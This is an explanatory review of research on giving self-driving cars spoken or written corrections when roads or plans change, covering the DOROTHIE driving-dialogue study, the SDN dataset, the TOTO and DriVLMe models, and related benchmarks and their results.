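# Correcting self-driving cars in spoken or written language when the road suddenly changes

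## What does it mean to correct a self-driving car with words?

A self-driving car's driving agent is the software that perceives the road, decides what to do and steers, in a real or simulated car. It follows a plan computed from a destination, a map and sensor readings. That plan can fail during a drive because the road has changed or the passenger wants something else. One remedy is a language correction, which is an instruction or piece of information that a person gives the agent during the drive, in their own spoken or written words, to change what it does next. The agent is replanning if it then computes a new plan because the old one no longer works.

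Suppose a passenger is riding to a friend's house and a fallen tree blocks the street. "Go round it on the left" changes the car's trajectory, which is its exact line and speed over the next few seconds. "Turn back and take Division Street" changes the path, which is the roads and turns the car takes. "Skip the house, go to the shop" changes the goal. All three are sensible corrections. Which one is right depends partly on the street, such as whether there is room on the left, and partly on what the passenger wants from the trip.

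The tree is an environmental exception, an unexpected change in the road or the weather. If the friend called to cancel the visit, that would be a task exception, an unexpected change in what the passenger wants. A cancelled visit nearly always changes the goal. A tree can lead to a correction at any of the three levels, and fog may require only a lower speed.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard cited in the rules of California's vehicle regulator, divides driving along similar lines. Strategic effort covers whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. Tactical effort covers manoeuvres such as overtaking, changing lanes and choosing a speed, and operational effort covers split-second adjustments of steering and brakes. A fully automated system takes over the tactical and operational parts, which the standard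 calls the "dynamic driving task", while the user keeps the strategic choices. Asking for Division Street or the shop is therefore like giving directions to a taxi driver, whereas asking the car to go round the tree on the left is an attempt to direct a manoeuvre that is part of the car's task.

Corrections also differ in how long they stay in force. *doPlan* (Roy, Tandon and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a request to turn left at this intersection with a request to keep the lane until the car has passed some construction and then move over for the next exit. To obey the second, the agent must hold its lane, notice when it has passed the construction, remember the exit and find a gap in the traffic. Most corrections also depend on grounding, which means linking words to the right things in the scene. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning* (Martinez-Sanchez,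 Roy and Greer, 2026) gives the example of a passenger who wants to get out just past the intersection, behind the gray car. The agent has to identify the car, work out where "past" begins and check that stopping there is legal.

### The layers of a driving agent

Engineers have traditionally built driving agents as a chain of separate programs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists these as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception uses camera images and other sensor readings to describe the car's surroundings, such as lane edges, a parked van or a large object across both lanes. Prediction estimates where moving objects will go. Planning usually has two parts. A route planner searches a street map for a way to the destination. A motion planner takes a manoeuvre, such as passing on the left, and uses the positions of nearby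 objects to compute a path and speed that the car can physically follow. The controller converts that path and speed into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Each correction at the fallen tree naturally enters this chain at a particular point. The shop becomes a new destination for the route planner. "Take Division Street" makes the route planner search again with the blocked street removed from the map. "Go round it on the left" goes to the motion planner, which still has to find room and can reject a requested path if it runs through the parked van.

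The traditional chain has no part that can interpret the sentence. A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to continue and answer it, can do this. *DriVLMe* (2024), for example, gives a language model video, the conversation so far and a planned route, and the model produces both a reply to the human and a driving action. The work used DOROTHIE, a simulation platform for conversations between a person and a car during unexpected events.

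*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that errors in perception also grow as they pass down the chain, and that hand-written rules tend to break in complex or rare situations. Many developers have therefore moved to end-to-end driving, in which they train the parts together for the quality of the final drive. Early versions had difficulty because the same camera picture can call for different actions, depending on where the car is going. Researchers therefore gave the network both the picture and a command from a short menu, such as left, right or straight on.

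A vision-language-action model (VLA) goes beyond that menu and accepts free text. It is one neural network that takes camera images and text and outputs a driving action or trajectory. Hu and colleagues write the general form as a = H(F(x)), where x is all the inputs, including the images, the words and the car's own speed and steering. F is a large model that merges them into one internal representation, which H converts into the action a. The action may be a list of points for the car to reach at set times, a profile of speed and curvature, or direct values for steering, throttle and brake. The formula doesn't guarantee that the words influence the action, or that they do so by the right amount. The network has to learn that from its training examples.

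In what Hu and colleagues call a dual system, a slow vision-language model reasons about the scene and passes guidance to a fast planner, which works out the trajectory and can enforce physical and safety limits. This division helps because a single model that must both reason and act in real time may be too slow. Like the older chain, a dual system also has a separate stage where software can check a spoken request before the car acts on it.

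### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a model's output with a recording. For example, the recording might show a human driver steering left round the fallen tree. The testers show the model the images up to a certain moment, add an instruction, and measure how far its proposed trajectory is from the one the human drove. A common measure is average displacement error, which is the distance between the proposed and recorded positions, averaged over all time steps. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat. But because the model's output never moves the car, they cannot show whether errors build up, how other road users would react or whether the model could recover from a mistake, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. They also tend to treat the recorded drive as the right answer, so a model that stopped short of the tree and waited would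 score badly even if that was the prudent choice.

In a closed-loop test the model does the driving, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what it meets next. If it swings too wide round the tree, it ends up on the far kerb and has to get back. *DriveE2E* (2025) lists two weaknesses of these tests. People often have to design the scenarios by hand, and simulated traffic that reacts to the car may react unrealistically. A compromise is to let the model drive while the other vehicles replay recorded movements, but then they never respond to it.

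With either method, a tester has to decide what to score. If the passenger asks for Division Street and the car instead eases past the tree without touching anything, it has driven well but ignored the request. If the passenger says "go left" and the car obeys and scrapes the van, it has followed the instruction but driven unsafely. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by defining instruction following as the ability to carry out the behaviour the passenger requested when several safe, legal and feasible ones are available. When the request conflicts with safety or feasibility, the paper calls for a safe response instead.

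### Who may speak to the car

The passenger knows why the trip is happening and can see out of the windows, though often from the back seat and with no duty to watch the road. Passengers have little formal authority. SAE International defines a passenger as a user with no role in operating the vehicle. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a January 2026 draft of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, lets a passenger summon a car or enter a destination, but not drive or monitor it. In cars without driver controls, passengers may be able to demand a stop, for instance with an emergency lever. Research prototypes give passengers more authority. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues tell their model always to put the passenger's instruction first unless it is unsafe, in which case the model should briefly explain and choose the safest alternative.

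A supervising driver sits at the wheel of a car that automates only part of the driving. They must watch the road and the software, and step in when the software makes a mistake. Companies that test more advanced cars give a test driver the same job. A supervising driver has full authority over the car and can take control by hand, so a spoken correction may save effort but is not the last safeguard.

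A remote assistant is a person elsewhere who helps a driverless car when it meets a situation it cannot manage, seeing the scene mainly through the car's cameras. Robotaxi companies already employ them. In one example from SAE International, a car cannot get past unannounced roadworks, so the assistant sends it a new pathway. In another, a car has stopped for an object that seems too large to drive over, and the assistant recognises an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. The car does all the driving in both cases. SAE's standard allows a remote assistant to revise the car's goals and tasks, but not to choose its destination. At the fallen tree, an assistant could send the car a way round, but someone else would have to decide to go to the shop instead of the house.

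Police officers and road workers stand outside the car. They may know nothing about the trip, but they often know what lies beyond the obstacle, and their instructions can carry legal force that a passenger's wishes lack. Greer, Fleig and colleagues (2026), in *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside*, argue for equipping cars with microphones, partly to pick up these people's shouts and whistles. Under the SAE standard, an officer who announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign creates a condition that the car must sense and respond to, but does not become a remote driver. Officials can also go through the company. The California draft provides for emergency messages that direct a whole fleet to leave or avoid an area. The adopted rules, announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and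 Transit*, also require companies to respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds.

These people can disagree. For example, the passenger may see room to the left of the tree, while the officer knows that a power line has come down behind it. An agent that gives all speakers equal weight has no way to decide whose instruction should take priority.

When someone corrects a self-driving car with words, the driving agent goes on driving and has to work out for itself what the words require. Someone who takes the wheel instead replaces the agent, at least for a while, as does a remote driver, who brakes, steers and accelerates from a distance in real time. Voice control of the radio or the heating does not affect the driving, and SAE International classes such adjustments as secondary tasks. Greer and colleagues note that older voice systems in cars relied on restricted sets of commands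 for navigation and entertainment. Dictating a new address to one of these systems is a borderline case because it changes the car's goal, but in a fixed form and without any reference to what is on the road.

### The argument for talking to the car, and the worry about it

Proponents point out that a trained model's decisions become unreliable when a situation resembles none of the examples it learned from. The passenger may be the only help available at that moment, because the engineers who could change the software are not in the car. Most passengers could not reprogram anything, but they can say what the thing in the road is or where the other drivers are turning off. Ordinary language is the one interface they already know, and it needs no agreed list of commands.

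Language can be useful even when the software fully understands the scene. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues show a road that traffic cones have suddenly made ambiguous, where the car could reasonably turn left into a parking lot or continue straight to the left of the cones. Better cameras would not settle the choice, because it depends partly on where the passenger wants to go. This is probably the more modest of the two arguments and the easier to defend, since the passenger only has to state a preference, not rescue the car.

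The opposing worry is that words are too slow in an emergency. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 14 metres a second. If the tree comes down 40 metres ahead, and a passenger needs one second to understand what has happened and two to say "go round it on the left", the car will reach the tree at about the moment the sentence ends, before the agent has processed a word. Braking on a dry road would have stopped the car in less than half that distance. BSI (2023), the British standards body, makes a similar distinction in its vocabulary for automated vehicles, which excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from remote assistance.

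Advice can also be wrong. The passenger may misjudge the gap, the speech recogniser may mishear "left", or the agent may take "it" to mean the van. A car that gives too much weight to words could then do worse than one with no passenger to advise it. *GridDriver* (2026), a paper on a planner that reasons in language, describes this as the risk of "language dominating visual evidence".

How serious the worry is depends largely on what the car can do before anyone speaks. Engineers design driverless cars with a fallback called a safe stop, in which the car stops without human help in as safe a place as it can reach. A car that has stopped short of the tree can wait for advice, question it and reject it, which it couldn't do if it needed the advice to avoid the tree.

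## What do people and cars say to each other when a road is blocked or a plan changes?

A car that has stopped short of a fallen tree has time to talk to its passenger. To find out what they would say to each other, Ma, VanDerPloeg and colleagues (2022) had people direct a simulated car through a series of errands and disrupted the trip along the way. Their platform, *DOROTHIE* (Dialogue On the ROad To Handle Irregular Events), runs on the driving simulator CARLA. Participants believed they were talking to a machine, but a hidden researcher drove the car and spoke for it, a setup called a Wizard-of-Oz study.

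### Two hidden operators

*Eliciting Conversation in Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2016) used two hidden experimenters in a driving simulator, one to speak for the car and one to drive it. Ma and colleagues later gave both jobs to one person, the Co-Wizard (operator), who tries to help the participant finish the trip. Their second hidden person, the Ad-Wizard (adversary), creates problems.

The adversary can create an environmental exception by bringing on rain or fog, changing the light, adding traffic or putting a roadblock on the car's route. For a task exception, the adversary adds, removes or changes a stop, and the participant sees a reason for the change in an on-screen message. One participant was told that they had left a bag at KFC. Another got a message from a friend who had already bought the drinks and wanted them to come straight over. The operator can't see the message or the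 list of stops, so they learn of the change only if the participant mentions it.

Each session began with a short story. In one, a friend called Annabel is moving house, and the participant has to collect things from two shops and then go to her new home to help clean. Sessions had between two and six stops, and the participant could choose the order of all but the last. The participant and the operator both saw the view from the front of the car and a map with street names and the car's position. But the researchers left some places off the operator's map, typically a friend's house or a person waiting for a lift. Since the operator did not know where Annabel lived, the participant could not just name her home as the destination. The participant had to describe the place or direct the car there street by street, and the operator had to ask questions. This is realistic, because a car's map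 is unlikely to show where a passenger's friends live, but it also means that some of the conversation in the data occurred only because the researchers withheld these locations.

In pilot studies, operators drove poorly and had to concentrate too hard when they steered freely. Sending the car from point to point was too rigid for trips that changed so often. Ma and colleagues settled on eight physical actions: follow the lane, change lane, turn at a junction, make a U-turn, stop, start, change the cruising speed by 5 kilometres an hour, and switch the lights on or off. A conventional motion planner and controller carried out each action.

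The operator also recorded intentions, which the paper calls mental actions. When the plan changed, the operator clicked the junctions on the new route. When the goal changed, they clicked the new landmark, and when the participant described a hidden place, they clicked their best guess at its location. After the session, the operator marked the sentences in which the participant had started, finished or dropped an errand. The data therefore show what the driver meant to do as well as what the car did, and they separate changes of goal from changes of path.

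Participants pressed a button to talk, and a synthetic voice read out the operator's replies to hide that a person was responding. The consent form asked participants to imagine that they had sent their car on errands and it had run into something unexpected, such as a fallen tree blocking the road. The researchers revealed the deception after the last session. Bad advice could not hurt anyone in the study, and people in a real car might be more hurried or more reluctant to advise it at all.

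### How the researchers recorded the conversations

Forty people took part in 183 sessions. The resulting dataset, Situated Dialogue Navigation (SDN), contains 18.7 hours of driving and 8,415 utterances. The average session lasted about six minutes and contained 46 utterances of about six words each. Ma and colleagues have published the transcripts, sensor recordings and logs, but release the speech only on request.

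Annotators first corrected the output of a speech recogniser, which in one session had turned "let's go to KFC" into "Lakota cabsi". They then split each utterance into dialogue moves, meaning the things a speaker does with words, and labelled each one. There are 14 moves, plus a label for irrelevant remarks. Six open an exchange:

- Instruct gives a command.
- Explain makes a statement.
- QueryYN and QueryW ask a yes-or-no question and an open question.
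- Check asks the listener to confirm something the speaker could have inferred.
- Align checks that the two sides are following each other.

The other eight moves are responses. Acknowledge and Confuse show whether the listener has understood. ReplyY, ReplyN, ReplyU and ReplyW answer with yes, no, unsure or the requested information. Clarify adds more than the question asked for, and Confirm repeats information back. Ma and colleagues group these last six under the heading Inform. The annotators also marked any action, street, landmark, object or task status mentioned in a move, and they call these details slots.

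To test whether the labels were reliable, several annotators labelled the same 20 sessions, which contained 1,045 utterances. Ma and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that would happen by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which two annotators agreed, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.77 for moves and 0.85 for slots. Both are high for judgements of this kind, although annotators sometimes disagreed about which move a speaker was making.

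### Who takes the initiative

Across the dataset, participants mostly gave instructions, and the operator mostly acknowledged and confirmed them. After an environmental exception, the operator took more initiative, describing the situation and asking for help, often referring to objects and manoeuvres. Participants gave fewer instructions and more information. After a task exception, participants gave more instructions, which often named a landmark or the status of an errand, and the operator confirmed more often.

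The result for task exceptions follows almost directly from the design, because only the participant saw the message. The result for environmental exceptions is more informative, because both sides saw the same road and the participant could have just ordered the car to take another route.

Fewer labelled instructions after a roadblock may not mean that participants directed the car less often, because annotators labelled a direction as a reply if it answered the operator's question. In one session from *SDN*, the operator asked what to do, and the participant suggested a U-turn at the intersection. The annotators labelled this a reply, but when the participant repeated the same sentence moments later, they labelled it an instruction. The two sides also tended to talk over each other when the operator was asking for directions, so annotators had to decide whether the participant's words were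 an answer.

The finding about the operator is also limited because five trained researchers took turns playing the car, and they chose to explain and ask. Their behaviour shows how a cooperative person would handle a roadblock in the car's place, but not how people would respond to a machine that asked clumsier questions or asked at a bad moment.

The finding still matters for design because it suggests that after a road change, the person and the car often work out what to do together, rather than the person simply giving an order. The car may have information about which manoeuvres are possible, while the person knows what the trip is for and perhaps something about the neighbourhood. In one conversation reproduced by Ma and colleagues, the car was on its way to pick up a friend, and the participant asked why it didn't turn right. The operator explained that a right turn would leave the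 car on the wrong side of the road for the friend, and offered another approach. The participant told the car to carry on with its original plan. If the car had treated the question as an order, it would have turned right and missed the friend.

Task exceptions can also require clarifying questions. In another conversation, a message announced that IKEA was closed. The participant asked for a U-turn and then a right turn onto Murfin Avenue, but did not name a new destination. The operator agreed to the turns, then asked whether they were still going to IKEA, since the destination might have changed too. The participant wanted to go to the 7-Eleven instead.

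A driving agent built only to receive commands could not take part in these exchanges. At the fallen tree, the agent would need to say something like "Both lanes are blocked, and I can turn back and take Division Street. Do you still want to go to the house?" It would also need to remember the answer for as long as it mattered. After going back to KFC for the forgotten bag, one participant asked to return to an aunt's house and checked that the car remembered where the house was.

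### Three tasks for a machine

Ma and colleagues turned the recordings into a benchmark with three tasks. At time τ, a model receives the street names and the landmarks available to the car (K), the map (M), the images and conversation so far (H_τ), and the actions and dialogue moves so far (A_τ).

In the first task, understanding, the model must predict the dialogue move and slots of what the participant just said. In the second, response, it must choose the car's next dialogue move and slots. In the third, navigation, it must choose the next physical action p and its angle α, such as a turn of 90 degrees to the right. An angle counts as correct if it is within 15 degrees of the recorded one.

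All three tasks use teacher forcing for scoring, so the model always sees the true past actions, even where it would have acted differently. Suppose the recorded car turned right at a roadblock and the model predicts a left turn. The scorer marks the prediction wrong, adds the right turn to the history and moves on to the next decision. Otherwise, the participant's next remark would be about a street that the model's car never entered.

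The rule makes the benchmark an open-loop test, in which the person never has to react to a model's mistake. The true history is also a strong clue to what comes next. For instance, if the last recorded action was a stop, the car is probably about to start again.

### How the first model did

Ma and colleagues built the Temporally-Ordered Task-Oriented Transformer (TOTO) as a baseline for later researchers. A transformer is a neural network that learns which parts of its input are relevant to one another. Separate, already trained networks first convert the text, speech and images into lists of numbers. TOTO adds a code to each item for the time at which it occurred, joins the items and passes them to a transformer. The transformer's output then goes to a separate part of the model for each task. The model receives the entire history of conversation and actions, but only a recent window of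 images and positions, because a full visual history would have taken too much computing power.

The researchers then removed one input at a time and retrained the model, a procedure known as ablation. They also tested models that had only one kind of input. These are the percentages of correct answers in towns that the models had seen in training:

| Model | Understanding: move | Response: move | Navigation: action | Navigation: action and angle |
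|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOTO, all inputs | 40.9 | 29.2 | 41.2 | 36.0 |
| Without past actions | 30.5 | 23.5 | 27.6 | 24.6 |
| Without current speech | 35.1 | 29.9 | 39.7 | 33.7 |
| Without map and landmarks | 42.6 | 29.3 | 44.6 | 39.1 |
| Without visual history | 41.9 | 29.1 | 42.0 | 36.1 |
| Text model alone, fine-tuned | 66.8 | 52.7 | 32.4 | 16.2 |
| Object detector alone | 31.5 | 24.4 | 31.5 | 31.5 |

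TOTO depended most on the past actions, which teacher forcing had supplied. Removing the map raised the navigation scores slightly, but by no more than the spread between runs. Removing the visual history made no measurable difference. The object detector was reasonably accurate when the researchers tested it separately, so the problem was probably in combining its detections with the words. Ma and colleagues conclude that a single end-to-end network may be unreliable when a task requires planning over a street map. *DriVLMe*, which later used the same benchmark, used a separate route planner.

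The bottom two rows of the table make TOTO look weaker still. A detector with no access to the conversation scored 31.5 per cent on understanding, with no variation between runs, probably because it guessed the most common move every time. TOTO beat the detector by about nine points on understanding and by less than five on the strictest navigation score. A text model fine-tuned on the conversations, with no other input, was far better than TOTO at understanding and response but much worse at navigation, where it chose the right action and angle only 16 per cent of the time. Recognising that someone has given an instruction is evidently a different skill from working out which turn it requires.

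TOTO scored higher in a town it had not seen in training, reaching 45.8 per cent on navigation actions. This is weak evidence that it could cope with new places, because the unseen town was smaller and had a simpler layout. The human operators relied on both maps and cameras, so the ablations do not show that these are useless in such conversations. TOTO was a small model trained on only 123 sessions, and its failures are a poor guide to what today's much larger models could do with the same information.

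Even these modest scores rest on assumptions that make the problem easier:

- An oracle, meaning a source of answers that is always right, tells the model when to act or speak. A real agent would have to notice for itself that the road was blocked and judge whether to ask for help.
- Conventional software carries out each chosen action perfectly, so the model never has to find a drivable line past an obstacle.
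- The model chooses a type of reply, such as an explanation, but does not have to put it into words.
- The scoring leaves out changes of speed and lights.

The benchmark gives a model no credit for slowing down or switching on the headlights, although operators could do both in the recorded sessions. This omission matters because the paper's own examples of what people would ask for when conditions change include slowing down in fog and switching on the headlights at night.

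### Later collections of driving talk

Ma and colleagues believed their dataset was the first in which language helps an agent replan its goals, paths and trajectories. Later datasets improve on it in some ways, mainly by using real roads, but they lack its live conversation.

*doScenes* (2024) added instructions to 1,000 short clips from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. Annotators watched each clip and asked what a passenger would have had to tell a taxi driver to produce the same behaviour, which the paper calls the taxi test. Martinez-Sanchez and colleagues quote one instruction, to turn left and then slightly right to avoid an obstruction. Roy and colleagues used the same test with 19 licensed drivers and accepted that several instructions could fit one drive. Their annotations do not specify when a passenger would have spoken.

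Both methods yield instructions that people wrote for real streets, which SDN cannot offer. But the annotators wrote each instruction to fit a drive that had already happened, so it always matched the recorded manoeuvre, and the car never asked a question, misunderstood them or refused a request. Such data can teach a model which motion goes with which words, but they contain no examples of the questions and explanations that the operators in *DOROTHIE* relied on when the road changed.

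*DRIVE* (2025) contains 3,500 dialogues of 6 to 14 turns between drivers and a car's assistant. They include the hesitations and self-corrections of ordinary speech, and cover topics such as navigation, emergencies and music. However, the scenarios were generated by GPT-4o, a language model, so the dialogues reflect a model's predictions of what people would say. They are therefore useful for training a system to handle untidy speech, but are poor evidence of how people behave at a roadblock.

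Researchers have also continued to use hidden operators to study what people say about events on the road. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025), participants watched six 30-second recordings, including two crashes and two near-crashes, and asked questions of what appeared to be the car's software. They wanted explanations, and nothing they said could change the outcome. In *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), participants drove a simulator and handled the hazards themselves, so there was no driving agent to correct. A voice agent played scripted remarks after each hazard.

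*DialNav* (2025) comes closer to the two-way exchange in SDN. One person moves through a simulated house and asks a remote guide for directions. The guide can't see where the navigator is and has to work it out from descriptions of the furniture, so the navigator has a reason to ask informative questions. Some navigators also checked an instruction before following it. One asked whether "sharp left" meant going between the stove and a table. The simulation uses fixed scans of 83 houses, so neither person has to deal with traffic or a route that closes while they are talking.

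## How well has a driving agent built for such dialogue replanned?

Several of the *DOROTHIE* researchers later built DriVLMe (2024), an agent that talks with a passenger while it drives a simulated car. It runs on Vicuna-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. *DriVLMe* tested the agent on live drives in which the road or the goal could change, and the car reached its final destination in 6 of 20 sessions. The paper traces the failures to specific causes, and later research has removed only some of them.

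### One decision, step by step

Each decision starts with video from the front of the car. CLIP, an image-recognition network that DriVLMe uses unchanged, divides each frame into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and converts every square into a list of numbers. To keep the input short, the agent averages these lists over time, giving one list per square, and separately across each frame, giving one list per frame. A small trained projection layer then converts the averages into a form that the language model can process together with words.

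The language model first describes the scene, for example by noting a car ahead and a free lane on the left. It then receives the conversation so far, the car's past actions and a reminder that it can use a planning tool. In the paper's example, the passenger wants to go to IKEA, and the model writes "plan(ikea)". The route planner takes the destination and the car's position, finds the shortest route and returns one direction for each intersection (left, right, straight on or U-turn). The model reads this list, picks one of the eight physical actions from SDN and writes a reply, such as "Ok, I will go to IKEA." A conventional motion planner carries out the action.

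This arrangement suits changes of goal. If the passenger decides on KFC instead, the model only has to write a different name, and the planner finds the route. It suits changes of path less well, because the planner accepts only a landmark and a position. The model has no way to enter that a fallen tree has closed a street, so the planner will keep returning that street as long as it is on the shortest route. The planner also can't use a request to take Division Street or a description of a friend's house that isn't on the map, because neither names a landmark. In such cases the model has to work out each turn from the conversation, either without using the planner or by departing from its route.

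### What the model learned from

The researchers first trained only the projection layer, so that the language model could connect video with words about driving. They used 50,000 real driving clips from BDD-X, a public collection in which people describe and explain what the car does.

The researchers next trained the model on about 13,000 examples from the human conversations in SDN, which paired the view from the car with what the operator said or did. They marked by hand where a plan changed and treated the route the operator had driven as the correct one. These examples taught the model when to call the planner with a new name.

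For the last kind of data, the researchers replayed the SDN sessions in the simulator and recorded facts that the simulator stores exactly, such as the distance to the end of the road, the lanes open to the car, the object directly ahead, the state of the traffic lights and the weather. Templates turned these facts into sentences. Some templates include a lesson about driving, such as that the car must stop for a red light or choose a turn when it is close to the end of the road. The template for an obstacle gives only its type and distance, not what the car should do.

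### Results on recorded conversations

*DriVLMe* covers two of SDN's three tasks: choosing the car's next action, and choosing and wording its next reply. As before, the model always saw the true history. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Action, known towns | Action, new town | Type of reply, known towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOTO | 41.2 | 45.8 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4 | 53.0 | 67.5 | 11.0 |
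| GPT-4V (GPT-4 with images) | 52.0 | 63.5 | 6.5 |
| DriVLMe | 70.4 | 70.8 | 61.4 |
| DriVLMe without the route planner | 57.6 | 58.2 | 21.3 |
| DriVLMe without video input | 60.3 | 62.6 | 42.7 |
| DriVLMe without real driving clips | 62.4 | 65.9 | 60.9 |
| DriVLMe without human conversations | 68.7 | 69.8 | 19.1 |
| DriVLMe without simulator descriptions | 68.4 | 72.9 | 62.7 |

The table in the DriVLMe paper has two errors. The full model is labelled "DriveVLM", the name of a different system, and TOTO's score on replies is given as 40.9 per cent, which was its score for understanding the participant. TOTO scored 29.2 per cent on replies. The best earlier result on replies was 52.7 per cent, from the text model that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on the conversations, so DriVLMe's lead is about nine points.

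The paper also reports 71.3 per cent for the details of an action, such as the direction of a turn. This figure cannot be compared with TOTO's 36.0 per cent, which is the share of decisions in which both the action and its details were right. The 71.3 per cent must measure something else, because it is higher than the share of correct actions.

GPT-4 had no training on SDN, and the researchers tested it on only 200 decisions for each task and group of towns. In the new town, its action accuracy came within about three points of DriVLMe's, too small a difference to show which is better with so few decisions. GPT-4's very low score on replies may understate how sensible they were, because a sensible remark counted as wrong if the human operator had made a different type of remark. DriVLMe scored almost as low on replies when trained without the human conversations, so those conversations may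 mainly have taught it the operators' habits.

Removing the route planner lowered DriVLMe's score for actions by 13 points, more than any other change. It also lowered the score for replies by 40 points, perhaps because so many replies confirm a destination or a turn. Removing video also hurt performance, whereas TOTO had done no worse without its visual history. Removing the simulator descriptions made little difference in known towns and slightly improved the model's choice of actions in the new one. The researchers explain that these descriptions mostly helped with lane changes, which the new town does not require.

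In a further test on real recordings from BDD-X, DriVLMe predicted the car's speed and turning angle after extra training. It met the strictest tolerance for the angle in 61 per cent of cases, slightly more often than DriveGPT4, a leading model of the time. But its root-mean-square error, which penalises large mistakes heavily, was almost four times as high. DriVLMe's predictions were often very close but sometimes badly wrong, and large errors matter most in a moving car.

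### Twenty drives with people

In the closed-loop study, people followed a storyboard and directed the simulated car in their own words. Some named a distant goal, such as a KFC, and others asked for one manoeuvre at a time. During a drive, rain might start, the person change the goal, or an obstacle appear in front of the car. A session succeeded if the car reached its final goal.

All six successes involved either one distant goal or a single change of goal. The agent coped with rain, although the measure did not reward slowing down. It struggled with obstacles and with several short instructions in a row. The paper does not break down the 20 sessions by condition, so the success rate for changes of goal alone is unknown. Still, the pattern matches DriVLMe's design. The agent had a tool for the simplest kind of task exception and could manage it, but it had difficulty with obstacles, the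 environmental exception most like the fallen tree.

In one drive in *DriVLMe*, the agent replanned successfully but then made driving errors. The car was heading for a Shell station when the passenger asked to go to KFC instead. The agent sent the new destination to the planner and began to follow the new list of turns. Later, a car in front stopped suddenly, and the agent failed to stop. At the last intersection, it failed to predict a turn, and the car stalled. The planner supplies a direction for every intersection, so the agent probably had the right turn in its input but did not act on it.

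### Stopping and seeing

The researchers blame the failure to stop on unbalanced training data. Most recorded driving consists of following a lane or keeping a safe distance from the car ahead, so a model that imitates it favours those actions and seldom predicts "stop". Larger datasets are just as unbalanced. According to *FlowDrive* (2025), a million scenarios sampled from nuPlan, a large set of real drives, might include 350,000 in which the car stands still and only one in which it changes lanes with another vehicle ahead. FlowDrive samples such rare manoeuvres more often during training.

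*RedLight-VLA* (Sai Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) instead gave the rare examples more weight, counting braking or pulling away from rest up to 15 times as much as ordinary driving. It also trained the model to output the state of the traffic light and the position of the stop line. On recorded drives, the share of cases in which the predicted trajectory overran the line at a red light fell only from 7.3 to 6.8 per cent, while false stops at green lights rose from 3.2 to 3.9 per cent.

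Driving agents have made more progress with obstacles, at least in simulation. *SteerVLA* (2026) pairs a vision-language model with a driving model and tests them in CARLA, the simulator DriVLMe used. The 220 test scenarios include construction sites and accidents ahead. SteerVLA scored 90.71 out of 100 on a measure that combines route progress with penalties for infractions, while SimLingo, an earlier model, scored 85.94. No passenger speaks in these scenarios, so the score doesn't measure how well the system follows instructions.

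DriVLMe also misread traffic lights and signs. The researchers put this down to its small 224-by-224-pixel images and its inability to read text. A distant traffic light covers only part of one square in CLIP's grid, and averaging over time probably blurs it further when the colour changes.

Newer models see much better at close range. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception*, a 2025 comparison, found that most small models read signs and told colours apart very well. One family, Qwen, read signs reliably at up to 30 metres. But accuracy on colours fell steadily with distance, while people's stayed high. In an example from *Beyond Scene Priors* (2026), a model wrongly called a distant signal green because the signal was too small in the night-time image for its colour to survive encoding. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical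 Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports that temporary speed limits and electronic message boards are still hard for models to read, especially with blur, glare or poor light. A passenger may therefore be able to read a message board at a construction site when the car cannot.

### Keeping a goal through a conversation

As conversations grew longer, DriVLMe sometimes lost track of a distant goal and sent the planner the wrong name, even though it received the whole history of the interaction at every decision. Because the model works out the destination afresh each time, one wrong guess can replace the entire route. Software that stored the destination until the passenger changed it would be less prone to this error, but it would still have to recognise a change.

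DriVLMe also sometimes took a new instruction as a sign that the passenger had dropped the earlier goal. For example, a passenger on the way to KFC who asks for a right turn at the next intersection is probably just adding a detail to the trip. The researchers attribute these mistakes to a lack of theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes and intends.

Researchers now study this distinction directly in text-based assistants. *TRIP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on long conversations, separates users who add a constraint but keep their goal from users who change the goal and need a new plan. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) adapts 414 tasks in programming, mathematics, database queries and the use of software tools. In its revisions, the user changes one requirement and the model must preserve all the others. The same design would suit a car. A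 passenger could ask to avoid a certain road and then change the destination from KFC to IKEA, and the tester could check whether the agent still avoided that road.

*Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), by researchers at BMW and several universities, studies a setting closer to driving. Its method generates a series of driver remarks meant to expose an assistant's failures, such as a request to reach Marienplatz without paying tolls. These assistants find routes and answer questions but don't drive the car. *The Agent Is Not Your Driver* (2026) points out that the talking agent in a self-driving car is also separate from the software that drives it. An assistant could therefore remember a whole conversation without any of it affecting how the car drives.

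Some driving models now have a memory written in ordinary language, but it holds a different kind of information. *Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-Based Memory* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AD-Memo, a model that regularly writes a short note about nearby objects and later receives its recent notes as input. At a junction where every driver must stop and the first to arrive goes first, a note might record that the car on the left arrived earlier. On recorded drives through such junctions, AD-Memo answered 51.7 per cent of questions about the scene correctly, against 35.3 per cent for a model with the same training but no memory. Its driving improved much less, with an average displacement error of 1.87 metres, against 1.95 for the model without memory.

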